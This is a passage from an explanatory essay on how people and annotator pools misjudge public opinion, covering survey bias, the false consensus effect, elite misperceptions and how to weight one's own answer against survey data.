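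| People asked | Weight, random sample | Weight, one unusual group | Remaining uncertainty, random sample | Remaining uncertainty, one unusual group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 16.6 | 17.2 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 12.0 | 14.6 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 8.6 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.62 | 4.6 | 12.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 12.0 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

The loss from coming from an unusual group is small for one person but much larger for a pool. With 40 people, it lowers the weight from 0.95 to 0.62 and more than doubles the remaining uncertainty. Adding more people can raise the weight only to 0.64, the same weight as four random members of the public would get.

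A large pool can also make its users overconfident. An analyst who treated the 40 annotators as a random sample would report a standard error of √(900/40), or 4.7 points. The true standard error is √247.5, or 15.7 points. With 1,000 annotators, the reported error would fall below 1 point, but the true error would still be about 15.

The running example assumes a large group deviation, with D making up 20% of the variance among the annotators' answers. The shares that Wang and colleagues measured are much lower, but they still limit how much adding annotators can help. If this share, the intraclass correlation, is ρ, an unlimited pool from one ordinary group gives an estimate only as accurate as one from 1/ρ people chosen at random from the population. That is 16 people at 6.2%, the highest figure in D3CODE, and 59 at 1.7%, the highest in DICES.

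Wang and colleagues found the same effect of averaging when they asked language models to predict the labels. When the models were prompted to reason about each annotator's background, their accuracy on individual labels stayed at about 0.59. But when they predicted the share of annotators who would call a text offensive, the same prompting reduced the mean squared error from 0.191 to 0.128. Averaging had removed the individual differences that hid the effect of background.

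All of these datasets, however, compare annotators with other annotators, such as older ones with younger ones, so they cannot show how far annotators as a whole differ from people who would never take such work. The finding that demographics explain little is only partly reassuring, because D for the whole pool could be large even if every demographic group in it gave the same answers.

### More groups instead of more people

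A company can reduce the shared part of the error by hiring annotators from several groups. If G equally large groups have independent deviations, the deviations partly cancel and the first term falls from D to D/G. In the running example, 40 annotators would get a weight of 0.86 if they came from five such groups, compared with 0.62 if they all came from one.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make a related calculation for annotators who work in clusters, such as teams at the same vendor. If answers within a cluster of n people have a correlation of ρ, the number of people should be divided by

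1 + (n − 1)ρ.

This is the design effect, a standard correction in survey statistics. With clusters of 200 and an illustrative correlation of 0.1, it is 20.9, so 1,000 annotators provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. In clusters of 100, the same 1,000 would provide about as much as 92. Nobody has measured this correlation among the annotators who train reward models.

Hiring annotators through more vendors helps average out only the biases that differ between vendors. If every vendor recruits people who are comfortable online, need the income and follow the same instructions, any effect these shared factors have on their answers remains in the average.

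### The vaccine surveys

In the spring of 2021, two large surveys tracked how many American adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group, working with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and the Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks. Valerie Bradley, Shiro Kuriwaki and colleagues compared both surveys with official vaccination records in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (2021).

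By May, the Facebook survey was 17 percentage points too high and the Census survey 14. A much smaller survey by Axios and Ipsos, with about 1,000 respondents a week from a carefully recruited panel, stayed close to the records. Bradley and colleagues calculated that 250,000 responses to a survey like the two larger ones could be no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people.

Xiao-Li Meng, one of the co-authors, had explained how this can happen in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data* (2018). The difference between a sample's average and the population's is exactly

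ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population, f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and ρ is the correlation across the whole population between taking part (coded as 1 or 0) and the answer. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation, and it is not the same quantity as the ρ in the design effect. If vaccinated people are slightly more likely to respond, ρ is slightly above zero.

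When a survey reaches only a small fraction f of the population, the middle term, √((1 − f)/f), is large, so even a small correlation can produce a large error. The Facebook survey reached about one American adult in a thousand each week, which makes this term about 32. About 60% of adults had received a dose, so σ was about 0.49. With these values, a correlation ρ of only about 0.01 produces an error of 17 points. In a random sample of the same population, ρ would typically be about 0.00006.

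Meng's best-known example is the 2016 US presidential election. He estimated that the correlation between being a Trump voter and reporting it in a poll was about −0.005. With that correlation, polls with a combined 2.3 million respondents, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

If ρ stayed the same, a larger sample would reduce the error, because √((1 − f)/f) falls as f rises. But when all the new participants come from the same unusual group, ρ rises as they join and the error stays at g, which agrees with the pool formula.

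Annotators make up a tiny fraction of the people whose preferences they represent. If 1,000 annotators represented all 255 million American adults, the middle term would be about 505. With σ at 30 points, a correlation of 0.001 between being an annotator and liking medical AI would put their average 15 points too high.

### Reweighting a skewed sample

Pollsters can sometimes get good estimates from very unrepresentative samples. Wei Wang, David Rothschild, Sharad Goel and Andrew Gelman polled users of the Xbox games console in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, and published the results in *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (2015). Of the about 346,000 participants, 93% were men and 65% were under 30, compared with 47% and 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, who lost.

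The researchers corrected the answers with multilevel regression and poststratification. They divided voters into 176,256 types by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. Many types had few respondents or none, so the multilevel regression used shrinkage again, estimating each type's support for Barack Obama partly from similar types and relying on them more when the type had few respondents. Poststratification then averaged the estimates, weighting each type by its share of the electorate according to the 2008 exit poll. The corrected figures were in line with those of leading poll analysts and close to the final result.

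The same method can partly correct a group deviation among annotators. Suppose 32 of 40 annotators are under 35 and rate their comfort with medical AI at 70 on average, while the 8 older ones average 50. The raw average is 66. If 30% of the public is under 35, the reweighted average is 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 50 = 56.

Reweighting by age bases 70% of the estimate on eight people. With S at 900 within each age group, this increases the variance from individual differences from 22.5 to about 58. If age accounts for two-thirds of D, reweighting is still well worth doing, because it raises the pool's weight from 0.62 to 0.75. If age accounts for only a tenth of D, the weight falls slightly, to 0.61.

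With 400 annotators in the same proportions, reweighting would help even in the second case, raising the weight from 0.64 to 0.66. A large pool lets an analyst measure the differences between groups within it and correct for them.

Petrova and colleagues used a method of this kind to rank their 28 models. They estimated an overall score for each model and adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match census data. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* describes a similar method for labels, called jury learning, from 2022. It predicts how individual annotators would label a text, then draws a simulated jury whose demographic make-up the developer chooses.

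Reweighting removes only the differences that its categories capture. It assumes that a 60-year-old annotator answers like other 60-year-olds of the same sex, education and so on. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by education, race, age and sex, but still overestimated the vaccination rate by 14 points, because people who answered the survey were more likely to be vaccinated than similar people who did not.

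The Xbox pollsters knew each person's party and previous vote, which predict the next vote very well. That advantage is hard to reproduce, since age and sex predict opinions of an AI model's answers much less well. A company could get closer by asking its annotators some calibration questions from a good public survey, such as Pew's questions about AI, and adding their answers to the categories. It would also need to know how common each combination of answers and background is among the public.

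None of this helps someone who has only their own answer. A developer who rates her comfort at 80 has one rating from one group, so she can't compare groups or reweight them. She needs outside data to correct for her group.

A pool has the same problem with groups it does not contain. Only one of the 19 InstructGPT labellers who answered the survey was over 54, and none was over 64. People over 54 make up nearly 40% of American adults, so reweighting the 19 by age to match the public would give that one person nearly 40% of the weight. With S at 900, that answer alone would make the result no more precise than a random sample of about seven people. Multilevel regression would instead rely on the younger labellers' answers, which works only if older people think much as they do, and one person's answer is too little to check that.

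## How people in unusual positions estimate public opinion

Most people who wonder what the public thinks have no survey or pool of annotators to consult, so they guess. Their guesses show how much weight they give their own answers.

Nelson (2014), in *You know what's on our shopping list*, reports a survey he ran with Minah Jung. They asked 397 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, whether they had bought each of 18 common items on their last trip to the supermarket, and what percentage of the other respondents had bought it. (Half of them answered about their next trip instead, with much the same results.) For laundry detergent, the actual figure was 42%, but buyers estimated 69% on average and non-buyers 29%.

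This gap of 40 points is wider than the 33 points that a uniform prior would justify. People would produce it if they began by thinking that 48% of shoppers buy detergent and then gave their own purchase a self-weight of 0.40. That much weight would be justified only if they had believed that nearly everybody or nearly nobody buying detergent was more likely than a share in the middle, which is implausible for people who regularly go to a supermarket.

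Buyers gave higher estimates than non-buyers for all 18 products. Yet when Nelson averaged everybody's estimates for each product, the averages correlated with the true percentages at 0.95. For detergent, the average was about 46%, only 4 points too high, because the buyers' and non-buyers' errors largely cancelled out. They cancelled because people were estimating purchases within their own group, so the share of buyers among the guessers was the true percentage. If 80% of the guessers had been buyers, the average would have been 61%.

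### Typical and untypical people project equally

The detergent buyers had no particular reason to think they were unusual. People who know they are unusual should give their own answers less weight.

Krueger and Clement checked whether more typical students projected more, as they would have if they had known how typical they were. For each of 122 Brown students who judged 40 personality statements, they calculated how closely the student's answers matched the national percentages (typicality) and how closely the student's estimates followed those answers (projection). The correlation between the two was 0.003. The untypical students projected as much as everyone else, so their estimates leaned furthest toward their own answers.

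Each student's typicality score was a correlation across only 40 statements, with a sampling error of about 0.16, and the scores averaged just 0.18. Much of the difference in typicality between students was probably chance, so the experiment could have missed a modest tendency to discount. Still, Krueger and Clement chose conditions that usually keep projection small, including a very broad target population and a large number of statements.

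Feedback made the students more accurate. Those who saw the true percentage after each estimate were off by about 19 points on average, compared with 22 for the others, because they learned to give less extreme estimates. But students who agreed with a statement still gave estimates 9 to 13 points higher, on average, than students who disagreed, whether or not they had received feedback or a warning about the bias.

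In a second experiment, 97 students said whether they agreed that criticism or scolding hurt them terribly. Those who agreed estimated that 66% of people would agree, and those who disagreed estimated 45%. Each student then learned the answer of another person, whom the computer appeared to pick at random from earlier participants, and guessed that person's estimate. They guessed 66% for a person who agreed and 48% for one who disagreed, so they predicted well how much other people project from their own answers.

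The students then estimated the percentage again for themselves. Those who agreed but had seen somebody disagree estimated 59% on average, while those who disagreed but had seen somebody agree estimated 47%. Both groups knew of one yes and one no, so they should have given the same estimate. Overall, a student's own answer shifted the estimate by 21 points and the other person's answer by less than 10.

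The third experiment used the sandwich-board study. Krueger and Clement asked 222 students at Brown and the University of Rhode Island to estimate how many of the Stanford students had agreed to wear the board, and then to imagine meeting first one, then three, then 20 of the Stanford participants, all of whom said they had agreed. Before these reports, students who would have worn the board themselves gave estimates 20 points higher than those who would have refused. After 20 unanimous reports, the gap was still 15 points, when on a uniform prior it should have been about 4.

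Both groups also learned too little from the 20 reports. Their estimates rose only to 67% and 52%, whereas the rule of succession gives 96% and 91%. Another 97 students did the same task with coloured chips and also revised too cautiously. After drawing a single blue chip from an urn of unknown contents, three-quarters of them still estimated that half the chips were blue. People seem to find a sample of one much more informative when the sample is themselves than when it is a chip.

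Some people may adopt a view because they think it is popular, which would produce the same gap without any projection. Krueger and Clement tested this by varying the order of the questions. Of the students who read about the unanimous sample before deciding, 43% said they would wear the board, compared with 31% of those who decided first. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the experiment does not rule out some influence of perceived popularity on the students' choices.

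### When other people's answers are easy to see

Economists obtained different results when they paid people for accurate estimates and showed them some of the other participants' actual choices. In *The False Consensus Effect Disappears if Representative Information and Monetary Incentives Are Given*, Engelmann and Strobel (2000) ran five sessions with 16 participants each. The participants made a series of choices between two options, such as taking their payment now or a month later with 10% interest. In half the rounds, they saw the choices of four randomly selected participants before estimating those of the remaining eleven.

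In all five sessions, participants gave their own choice less weight than they gave the choices they had been shown. They still treated their own choice as evidence but made too little use of it. By Engelmann and Strobel's stricter definition, this is the opposite of a false consensus effect.

In a later experiment, published as *Deconstruction and reconstruction of an anomaly* (2012), the same economists tested whether the result depended on how easy the information was to find. They divided the 16 students in each session into groups of four and gave each student €10. Every student could then call for a lottery, which took €2 from each member of the group and gave €10 to one of them at random. Afterwards the students estimated how many of the 12 people in the other groups had called for a lottery. An exactly correct answer earned €15.

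Some students learned how many lotteries their group had called for. Others learned only how much money they now had, from which they could work out the same number. A student with €16, for example, must have won one lottery out of two, since 10 − 2 × 2 + 10 = 16. A final digit of 8 means one lottery, 6 means two, 4 means three and 2 means four.

The four members of a group had equivalent information, so those who had called for a lottery should have given the same estimates on average as those who had not. In the 2004 version of the paper, Engelmann and Strobel report that when students knew the number of lotteries, their estimates leaned away from their own choices in all but one of the groups that could be compared. When students had to work out the number from their payoff, their estimates leaned toward their own choices in every group. Most of them apparently never noticed that they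 could tell from their payoff what the others had done.

Other students had to give an estimate before they saw any information. Their first estimates leaned toward their own choices, but they revised them as much as they should have once they saw the number of lotteries. Engelmann and Strobel conclude that the false consensus effect comes from a failure to process information, and that people do not regard their own choices as special.

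That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Krueger and Clement's third experiment, where the answers of 20 people were in plain view and students still relied on their own. But those 20 people were imaginary and the students earned nothing for being accurate, whereas Engelmann and Strobel's participants saw real choices by people in the same room and had money at stake. Nobody seems to have tested which of these differences matters.

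Information about public opinion usually resembles the harder version of the lottery experiment. A developer who wants to know how the public feels about medical AI may have heard a neighbour complain about a hospital chatbot or noticed that her parents never use one. Nobody has labelled these observations as data or added them up, so she may not think of them when she estimates public opinion.

Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, doubt that a lack of information explains the false consensus effect. They asked 154 students at the University of Warwick about their height, weight, happiness, politics and brand of mobile phone, and paid a £5 bonus if a randomly chosen estimate about the student body came within 10% of the truth. The students' estimates leaned toward their own characteristics even for height and weight, which anyone on campus can observe. Students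 near the extremes overestimated how many others were like them, while those near the average judged their own position fairly well.

Random errors alone would produce part of that pattern. A man taller than 98% of his fellow students can overestimate the percentage who are shorter by at most two points, so nearly any mistake makes him think tall men are more common than they are. Proto and Sgroi suggest another cause that matters more for people in unusual positions. People spend time with others like themselves, and may treat each of these acquaintances as an independent observation.

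### Why asking acquaintances doesn't solve the problem

Asking around is an obvious remedy for relying too much on oneself, but whether it works depends on homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves.

For *Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (2017), Lee, Karimi and colleagues surveyed 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea about characteristics such as smoking and giving to charity. Participants said whether each characteristic applied to them, how common it was among the people they met face to face at least twice a year, and how common it was in their country. Lee and colleagues compared their estimates for the country with national surveys.

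When participants mixed mainly with people like themselves, people in the minority overestimated the minority's size and people in the majority underestimated it. These errors were much smaller, and sometimes reversed, when participants mixed more with people unlike themselves. The errors were also larger for smaller minorities. Random mistakes explain some of this, because guesses can't go below zero percent and so are more likely to be too high for small groups.

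Lee and colleagues then built a mathematical model of a network in which people report what they see among their acquaintances, with no bias in how they think. The model produced the same overall pattern, so homophily can create what looks like projection even in people who never consult their own opinion.

In the model, combining people's own impressions with their acquaintances' impressions improved estimates in networks where people mostly knew people unlike themselves, but not significantly in networks where they mostly knew people like themselves.

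Suppose that 20% of the population holds some view, that everyone has the same number of acquaintances, and that 90% of the acquaintances of people who hold the view hold it too. A woman with this view, judging by her acquaintances, will guess that 90% of the population shares it. Because acquaintance is mutual, only 2.5% of the acquaintances of people without the view hold it. If she asks all her acquaintances for their estimates, the average will be 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 2.5%, or about 81%, which is still about four times the true figure.

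If only 5% of her acquaintances shared her view, people who don't hold it would find that about 24% of their acquaintances do. Her acquaintances' estimates would then average about 23%, which is close to the truth and far better than her own 5%. Asking acquaintances for their estimates works best for people who already know many others with different views, though these people need the help less.

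A developer who asks ten colleagues how they feel about medical AI has the same problem as a company whose ten annotators all come from one unusual group. Her colleagues' agreement may also make her more confident than she should be.

### Elites who think the public agrees with them

People who work in politics project their own views onto the public, even though they have better access to opinion polls than students do and more reason to read them. For *The People Think What I Think* (2024), Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira asked unelected American elites, including senior officials, lobbyists, judges, law clerks and political journalists, whether they supported each of ten policies and what percentage of the public did. They then compared the estimates with a survey of likely voters.

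In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), Furnas said that elites who strongly favoured a policy overestimated public support by about 12 percentage points, and those who strongly opposed it underestimated support by about the same amount. Elites with weaker opinions made smaller errors in the same direction. He and LaPira had expected larger errors among strong partisans, people whose jobs depend on a party, and people who trusted only their own side's sources, but none of these characteristics made a difference.

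Baldwin, Becker and colleagues independently checked the published article in *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (2024). They report that the article estimates the error at about ten points in each direction, and they reproduced its main findings from the original code. The findings also largely held when they used a measure of public opinion from another nationally representative survey conducted at the same time, and when they tried different statistical models.

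Strong supporters and strong opponents were thus at least 20 points apart in their estimates of the same public, which is a large gap for people with access to polls. Someone who knows only that support lies between 25% and 75% should have a self-weight of about 0.08, which would put supporters and opponents about 8 points apart.

Besides projecting their own views, both Republican and Democratic elites overestimated public support for a carbon tax and underestimated support for a wealth tax. Other researchers have found that American elected politicians tend to think the public is more conservative than it is. Furnas's untested explanation is that politicians hear mostly from constituents with the time and money to contact them, who are often older, whiter and more conservative than the rest.

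### Elites who think the public disagrees with them

In estimates of public opinion on foreign policy, the shared mistakes are much larger than the effect of projection. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American research organisation, surveyed 4,852 foreign policy leaders and 13,687 members of the public in seven rounds between 2004 and 2024. The leaders came from government, Congress, universities, think tanks, the media and interest groups. They estimated public support for policies such as sending weapons to Ukraine or reducing the US commitment to NATO.

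The leaders' average estimate was clearly wrong on 23 of 24 questions. On average, 80% of leaders underestimated support for policies that would involve the United States more in the world, and 93% overestimated support for policies that would involve it less. In 2018 and 2020, at least 95% underestimated how many Americans thought international trade was good for the economy.

Across the 24 questions, the leaders' estimates had almost no correlation with actual public support (0.06). In comparable studies of domestic policy, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.97.

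Leaders who supported a policy generally gave higher estimates of public support than leaders who opposed it, so they were projecting to some extent. But even supporters of an active foreign policy underestimated how many people agreed with them, an error called pluralistic ignorance.

Pluralistic ignorance can occur together with the false consensus effect, because the two involve different comparisons. Suppose 70% of the public supports a treaty, leaders who support it estimate 55%, and leaders who oppose it estimate 45%. Supporters give higher estimates than opponents, which is the false consensus effect. But their estimate is also 15 points below the true figure, so they underestimate how many people agree with them, which is pluralistic ignorance.

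An experiment in the 2018 round examined where the leaders' error came from. Leaders and members of the public read about an African country whose army had invaded a weaker neighbour and was killing civilians. Half read that NATO supported military action against the invaders, and half read that NATO opposed it. All participants then said whether they would support sending American forces, and estimated how many Americans would.

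NATO's approval raised public support for the mission by 19 points, but leaders' estimates of it rose by only 4. The leaders underestimated support by 43 points when NATO approved and by 28 when it did not. The public also underestimated its own support, but by about 15 points less than the leaders did. Experience in government made no consistent difference, and the most educated leaders made the largest errors.

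Leaders made larger errors if they had underestimated, in two other questions, how many Americans wanted their country to take an active role in the world and how many valued trade. The political scientists who designed the experiment take this as evidence that leaders stereotype the public as isolationist. Some of the relationship could come from leaders who give low percentages whatever the question, but that habit would not explain why leaders overestimated support for cutting immigration or retreating from NATO.

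### When people project and when they stereotype

In 2004, the psychologist Daniel Ames proposed an account that could explain both kinds of error. He suggested that people estimate what a group thinks by first forming an impression of how similar the group is to them. They project their own views onto the group if it seems similar and rely on a stereotype if it seems different. The stereotype may contain some truth but tends to exaggerate the difference.

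In Robbins and Krueger's meta-analysis, people projected strongly onto their own groups but only slightly onto other groups, which fits this account. The difference did not depend on knowing a group for a long time, because people projected even more onto groups newly created in the laboratory than onto real social categories.

Foreign policy leaders have long thought of the public as unlike themselves: less informed, less interested in other countries and less willing to make sacrifices abroad. On Ames's account, that would lead them to stereotype. The elites in Furnas and LaPira's study may have seen themselves as ordinary citizens with opinions on taxes and health care, and so projected their own opinions onto the public. But neither study measured how similar the participants felt to the public, so Ames's account is plausible but untested on these groups.

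In the deviation model, stereotyping can cause a larger error than projecting because it distorts the prior expectation, m, which can have more weight than one's own view. The developer in the running example has a self-weight of 0.26, which leaves 0.74 for m. If she forgets that developers are 15 points more comfortable than the public, she overestimates the public's comfort by about 4 points. If she stereotypes the public and expects an average of 30 when she has good reason to expect 50, her estimate is about 15 points too low.

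Her error would be even larger if the stereotype also led her to ignore her own answer, because her estimate would then be 20 points too low. Giving less weight to one's own answer improves an estimate only if one has something better to rely on.

A developer can also picture the public in different ways. If she imagines people who already use her company's product, she will probably see them as similar to herself and project her views onto them. If she imagines people who distrust technology, she may exaggerate how much they disagree with her. AI researchers' guesses about the public's forecasts of conscious AI were too high for projection alone to explain, so the researchers may also have had a mistaken picture of the public.

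### Reducing officials' errors

Elected politicians have a strong incentive to know what voters want, and some researchers have tried to help them. Pereira (2021), in *Understanding and Reducing Biases in Elite Beliefs About the Electorate*, first examined how accurately politicians judge voters' opinions without help. Between 1985 and 2006, six surveys asked members of the Swedish parliament what most of their own party's voters thought about a total of 24 policies. Pereira compared their answers with surveys of those voters.

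The members identified the majority view 73% of the time. According to Pereira's statistical model, the probability of being right was 90% for a typical member who agreed with most of the party's voters on an issue, but only 52%, little better than chance, for one who disagreed. A member who only projected their own opinion onto voters would always be right in the first case and always wrong in the second, so the members evidently knew something about their voters besides their own opinions.

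Members' contacts also misled them. When white-collar voters disagreed with the party's majority, members were 12 points less likely to identify the majority view. The drop was about 18 points for members who never met blue-collar unions and about 12 for those who met them once or twice a month. When urban voters disagreed with the majority, accuracy fell by 12 points among members who grew up in cities and by 7.5 among those from the countryside. There was no such drop when lower-status voters disagreed with the majority.

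Politicians seem to overestimate how many voters agree with the kinds of people they know, as the network model would predict. Politicians who met with unions were more accurate, but the meetings may not be the reason, because those who already understood blue-collar voters may have sought out the unions.

Pereira ran a stronger test, an experiment with 2,917 local officials in Switzerland in November 2018, two weeks before a national vote. The officials predicted how their own municipality would vote on two proposals. One would have given the Swiss constitution priority over international treaties, and the other would have subsidised farmers who let their animals keep their horns. The official results later showed exactly how each municipality had voted.

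Some officials made their predictions without help. Others first guessed a few facts about their local electorate, such as how many people had voted for the nationalist Swiss People's Party, and then saw the official figures. A third group did the same and also read a warning that people tend to overestimate support for their own views.

Officials who saw the local figures were 6.4 percentage points more likely to predict the correct side on the treaty proposal than those who received no help. The improvement was about 3 points on the horned-cow proposal, too small to distinguish from chance, and about 5 points across both proposals.

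Officials who read the warning relied less on their own opinions than those who saw only the figures, but they were no better at predicting which side would win. Pereira suggests that this is because about two-thirds of the officials agreed with the majority in their municipality, so projecting gave them the correct answer. The others could not tell from a general warning that they were the ones who should stop projecting.

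The experiment may also have understated the warning's effect. Pereira counted a prediction as correct if the official named the winning side, so an official who lowered an estimate from 70% to 60% when the true figure was 55% would not have appeared more accurate. Every official who received the warning also received the local figures, so the effect of the warning alone is unknown.

The figures about the electorate probably helped because they gave officials something specific to use instead of a guess. Pereira had checked beforehand that the share of nationalist voters in a municipality predicted its results in similar referendums. Officials could have looked up the same figures, but the experiment showed them on the screen when they were needed, much as Engelmann and Strobel had done with the number of lotteries. This may not work everywhere. Pereira notes that Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter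 found less encouraging results when they tried to correct the beliefs of American state legislators.

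## How far to move from one's own answer toward survey data

A survey about medical AI would help the developer in the running example, as the local figures helped Pereira's Swiss officials. She would still have to decide how much weight to give her own answer.

### Weighting each source by its precision

Suppose she has several estimates of the same quantity, and their errors are independent and average zero. She gives them weights w₁, w₂ and so on, which add up to 1. If v₁, v₂ and so on are their error variances, the weighted average has an error variance of

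w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂ + …

Shifting a little weight from the second estimate to the first changes this total at a rate of 2(w₁v₁ − w₂v₂). This rate is zero when the total is at its minimum, so w₁v₁ = w₂v₂, and the same is true for every other pair. Each weight is therefore proportional to 1/v, the precision of that estimate. Statisticians call this inverse-variance weighting.

The developer has three estimates of the public's average comfort. Her prior expectation has variance V. Her own answer, minus the expected group deviation b, has error variance D + S, as in the deviation model. The survey average has an error variance that we can call U. Her self-weight is therefore

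w = [1/(D + S)] / [1/V + 1/U + 1/(D + S)].

Without a survey, 1/U drops out and the formula reduces to the earlier one, V/(V + D + S).

A random sample of 400 people has a sampling variance of 900/400 = 2.25, or a standard deviation of 1.5 points. But the survey may be biased, perhaps because people who like AI were more willing to answer. If she thinks this bias has a standard deviation of 4 points, she adds its variance of 16 to the sampling variance, so U is 18.25. The precisions are 1/400 = 0.0025 for her prior, 1/18.25 = 0.0548 for the survey and 1/1,125 = 0.0009 for her own answer. Her self-weight is 0.0009/0.0582, or about 1.5%.

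The table repeats the calculation for surveys of 400 people with different possible biases. It assumes that the survey average is 45 and that developers are about 15 points more comfortable than the public, so her answer of 80 is adjusted to 65.

| Possible bias of the survey (standard deviation) | Weight on prior | Weight on survey | Weight on own answer | Estimate of the public's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
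| None | 0.6% | 99.2% | 0.2% | 45.1 |
| 4 points | 4% | 94% | 1.5% | 45.5 |
| 10 points | 19% | 74% | 7% | 47.3 |
| 20 points | 43% | 42% | 15% | 50.2 |
| No survey | 74% | – | 26% | 53.9 |

If the only survey asked a different question, such as how people feel about AI in general, it may be realistic to allow for a miss of 20 points. Her own answer then still deserves a weight of about 15%. The two would deserve equal weight only if the survey could miss by 33 or 34 points.

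The number of respondents matters much less than the possible bias. With 4,000 respondents instead of 400, her self-weight in the second row would fall only from 1.5% to 1.4%. Even a tiny survey is useful, though. Questioning ten randomly chosen people, with the same possible bias of 4 points, would reduce her self-weight from 26% to about 7%. People in experiments often move much less than this, as the students who imagined 20 unanimous volunteers did.

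These weights apply when the survey's bias is unknown. If she knows its direction and size, she should subtract it from the survey result, just as she subtracts the group deviation from her own answer.

### How far surveys miss

Pollsters usually report a margin of error that covers only random sampling error. A blog post, *Survey Statistics* (2026), notes that errors also come from people the survey cannot reach, people who do not respond, and answers that fail to measure what they should. It discusses work by Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild, Goel and Gelman, who compared 4,221 polls from the last three weeks of 608 American state-level elections with the results. The typical error was about 3.5 percentage points, twice what the reported margins implied.

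Doubling the reported margin of error is not a safe general rule. A follow-up post, *survey statistics total margin of error ii* (2026), reports Raphael Nishimura's objection that small, carefully drawn random samples tend to have smaller total errors than very large non-random ones. For the Facebook vaccine survey, doubling would have given a margin of only about 0.4 points, far less than the survey's actual error.

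Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* provides better evidence on online surveys. In 2021 Pew put the same questions to six samples of about 5,000 American adults each. Three came from panels recruited by random sampling, and three were opt-in samples, which people join through advertisements or reward websites. Pew compared the answers with government figures on 28 topics, including smoking, employment and voting.

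The random panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8, but some errors were much larger. All three random panels overestimated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, presumably because people who vote are also more willing to answer surveys. The opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points on average.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, these averages correspond to standard deviations of about 3.3 and 7.3 percentage points. Yes-or-no answers vary more than ratings on the developer's comfort scale, so the equivalent errors on her scale are roughly 2 points for a random panel and 4 or 5 for an opt-in sample. Allowing for a possible bias of 4 points is therefore cautious for a good survey. But Pew could check only matters of fact, since there is no official count of opinions such as how comfortable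 Americans are with medical AI. Errors on questions of opinion may be larger.

Some of the opt-in error comes from insincere answers. Sen and Lahiri (2026), in *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys*, cite Kennedy, Mercer and Lau's finding that some people in these samples answer yes whatever the question. Estimates for certain groups stayed far from the truth even after reweighting. An opt-in survey that asked "Are you comfortable with AI answering medical questions?" could exaggerate the public's comfort for this reason alone.

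A survey can also cover the wrong people. Schonlau (2009) used a representative study of Americans aged 50 and over to compare those with internet access to the whole sample. On yes-or-no questions, the two differed by 6.5% on average. Adjusting for a few characteristics reduced the average difference to 3.7%, but many of the adjusted figures still differed significantly from those for the whole sample. Far more older people are online now, but a company that surveys only its own users has the same problem.

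The wording of a survey question can matter more than any of this. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, the share of people who think the government spends too little is more than 30 percentage points higher for "assistance to the poor" than for "welfare". The form of the question can matter too, as it did when Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers to guess their peers' forecasts. Even if a survey asked nearly the right question, the developer should allow for an error of several points. Translation adds a risk of unknown size when a survey covers several countries, although the difference in the Gödel case persisted after translation.

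Finally, surveys become less accurate as they age. Suppose the public's average comfort drifts up or down by about 3 points a year, with each year's movement independent of the last. A survey's error variance then grows by 9 a year. For a two-year-old survey of 400 people with a possible bias of 4 points, the developer's self-weight would rise from 1.5% to about 3%. After ten years it would be 7%. If opinion did drift this slowly, she should still give even an old survey far more weight than her own answer.

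The variances of independent errors add up. If she allows 3 points for non-response, 5 for wording and 4 for age, the total variance is 9 + 25 + 16 = 50, which gives a standard deviation of about 7 points. The weight on her own answer would then be 4%. The largest error adds the most variance, so she gains most by looking for a survey that fixes it, often one that asked a question closer to hers.

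### Calibration questions

When nobody has surveyed the public on the exact question, the developer can check how well her own answers predict the public's on similar questions that have survey results. She answers several of these before looking up the results, then subtracts the public's average from her own answer to each.

Suppose that on four related questions about AI in medicine, her answers exceed the public's by 25, 5, −5 and 15 points, for a mean of 10. The differences from this mean are 15, −5, −15 and 5 points. Their squares add up to 500, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of about 167.

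Her excess on a new question will probably vary around her long-run average with a variance of about 167. She estimated that average from four questions, and the uncertainty in her estimate adds 167/4, or about 42. The total predictive variance is therefore about 208.

She can now use 10 in place of the expected deviation b, and 208 in place of D + S. If she answers 80 to the new question and her prior mean is 50, her self-weight is 400/(400 + 208), or 0.66, and her estimate of the public's average is

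50 + 0.66 × (80 − 10 − 50) = 63.

Without the record, her self-weight was 0.26. The record raises it so much because she previously had no idea where she stood among developers. The variance of 900 allowed for her being anywhere from much warmer to much cooler than her colleagues. The record indicates that she is usually about 10 points above the public, so she can subtract that difference, leaving only the variation from question to question as error.

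A record can also lower the self-weight. If her excesses had been 60, −40, 30 and −10, their mean would still be 10, but the predictive variance would be about 2,400 and her self-weight only 0.14. Her answers would be a poor guide to the public's because the gap between them would vary so much.

Four questions are too few to tell these situations apart. If the excesses follow a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for their variance runs from about 53 to about 2,300, and the corresponding self-weights run from 0.86 down to 0.12. With 20 questions and the same observed variance, the self-weights would run from 0.80 to 0.52. That range is still wide, but she would be justified in relying on her own answer more than on her prior.

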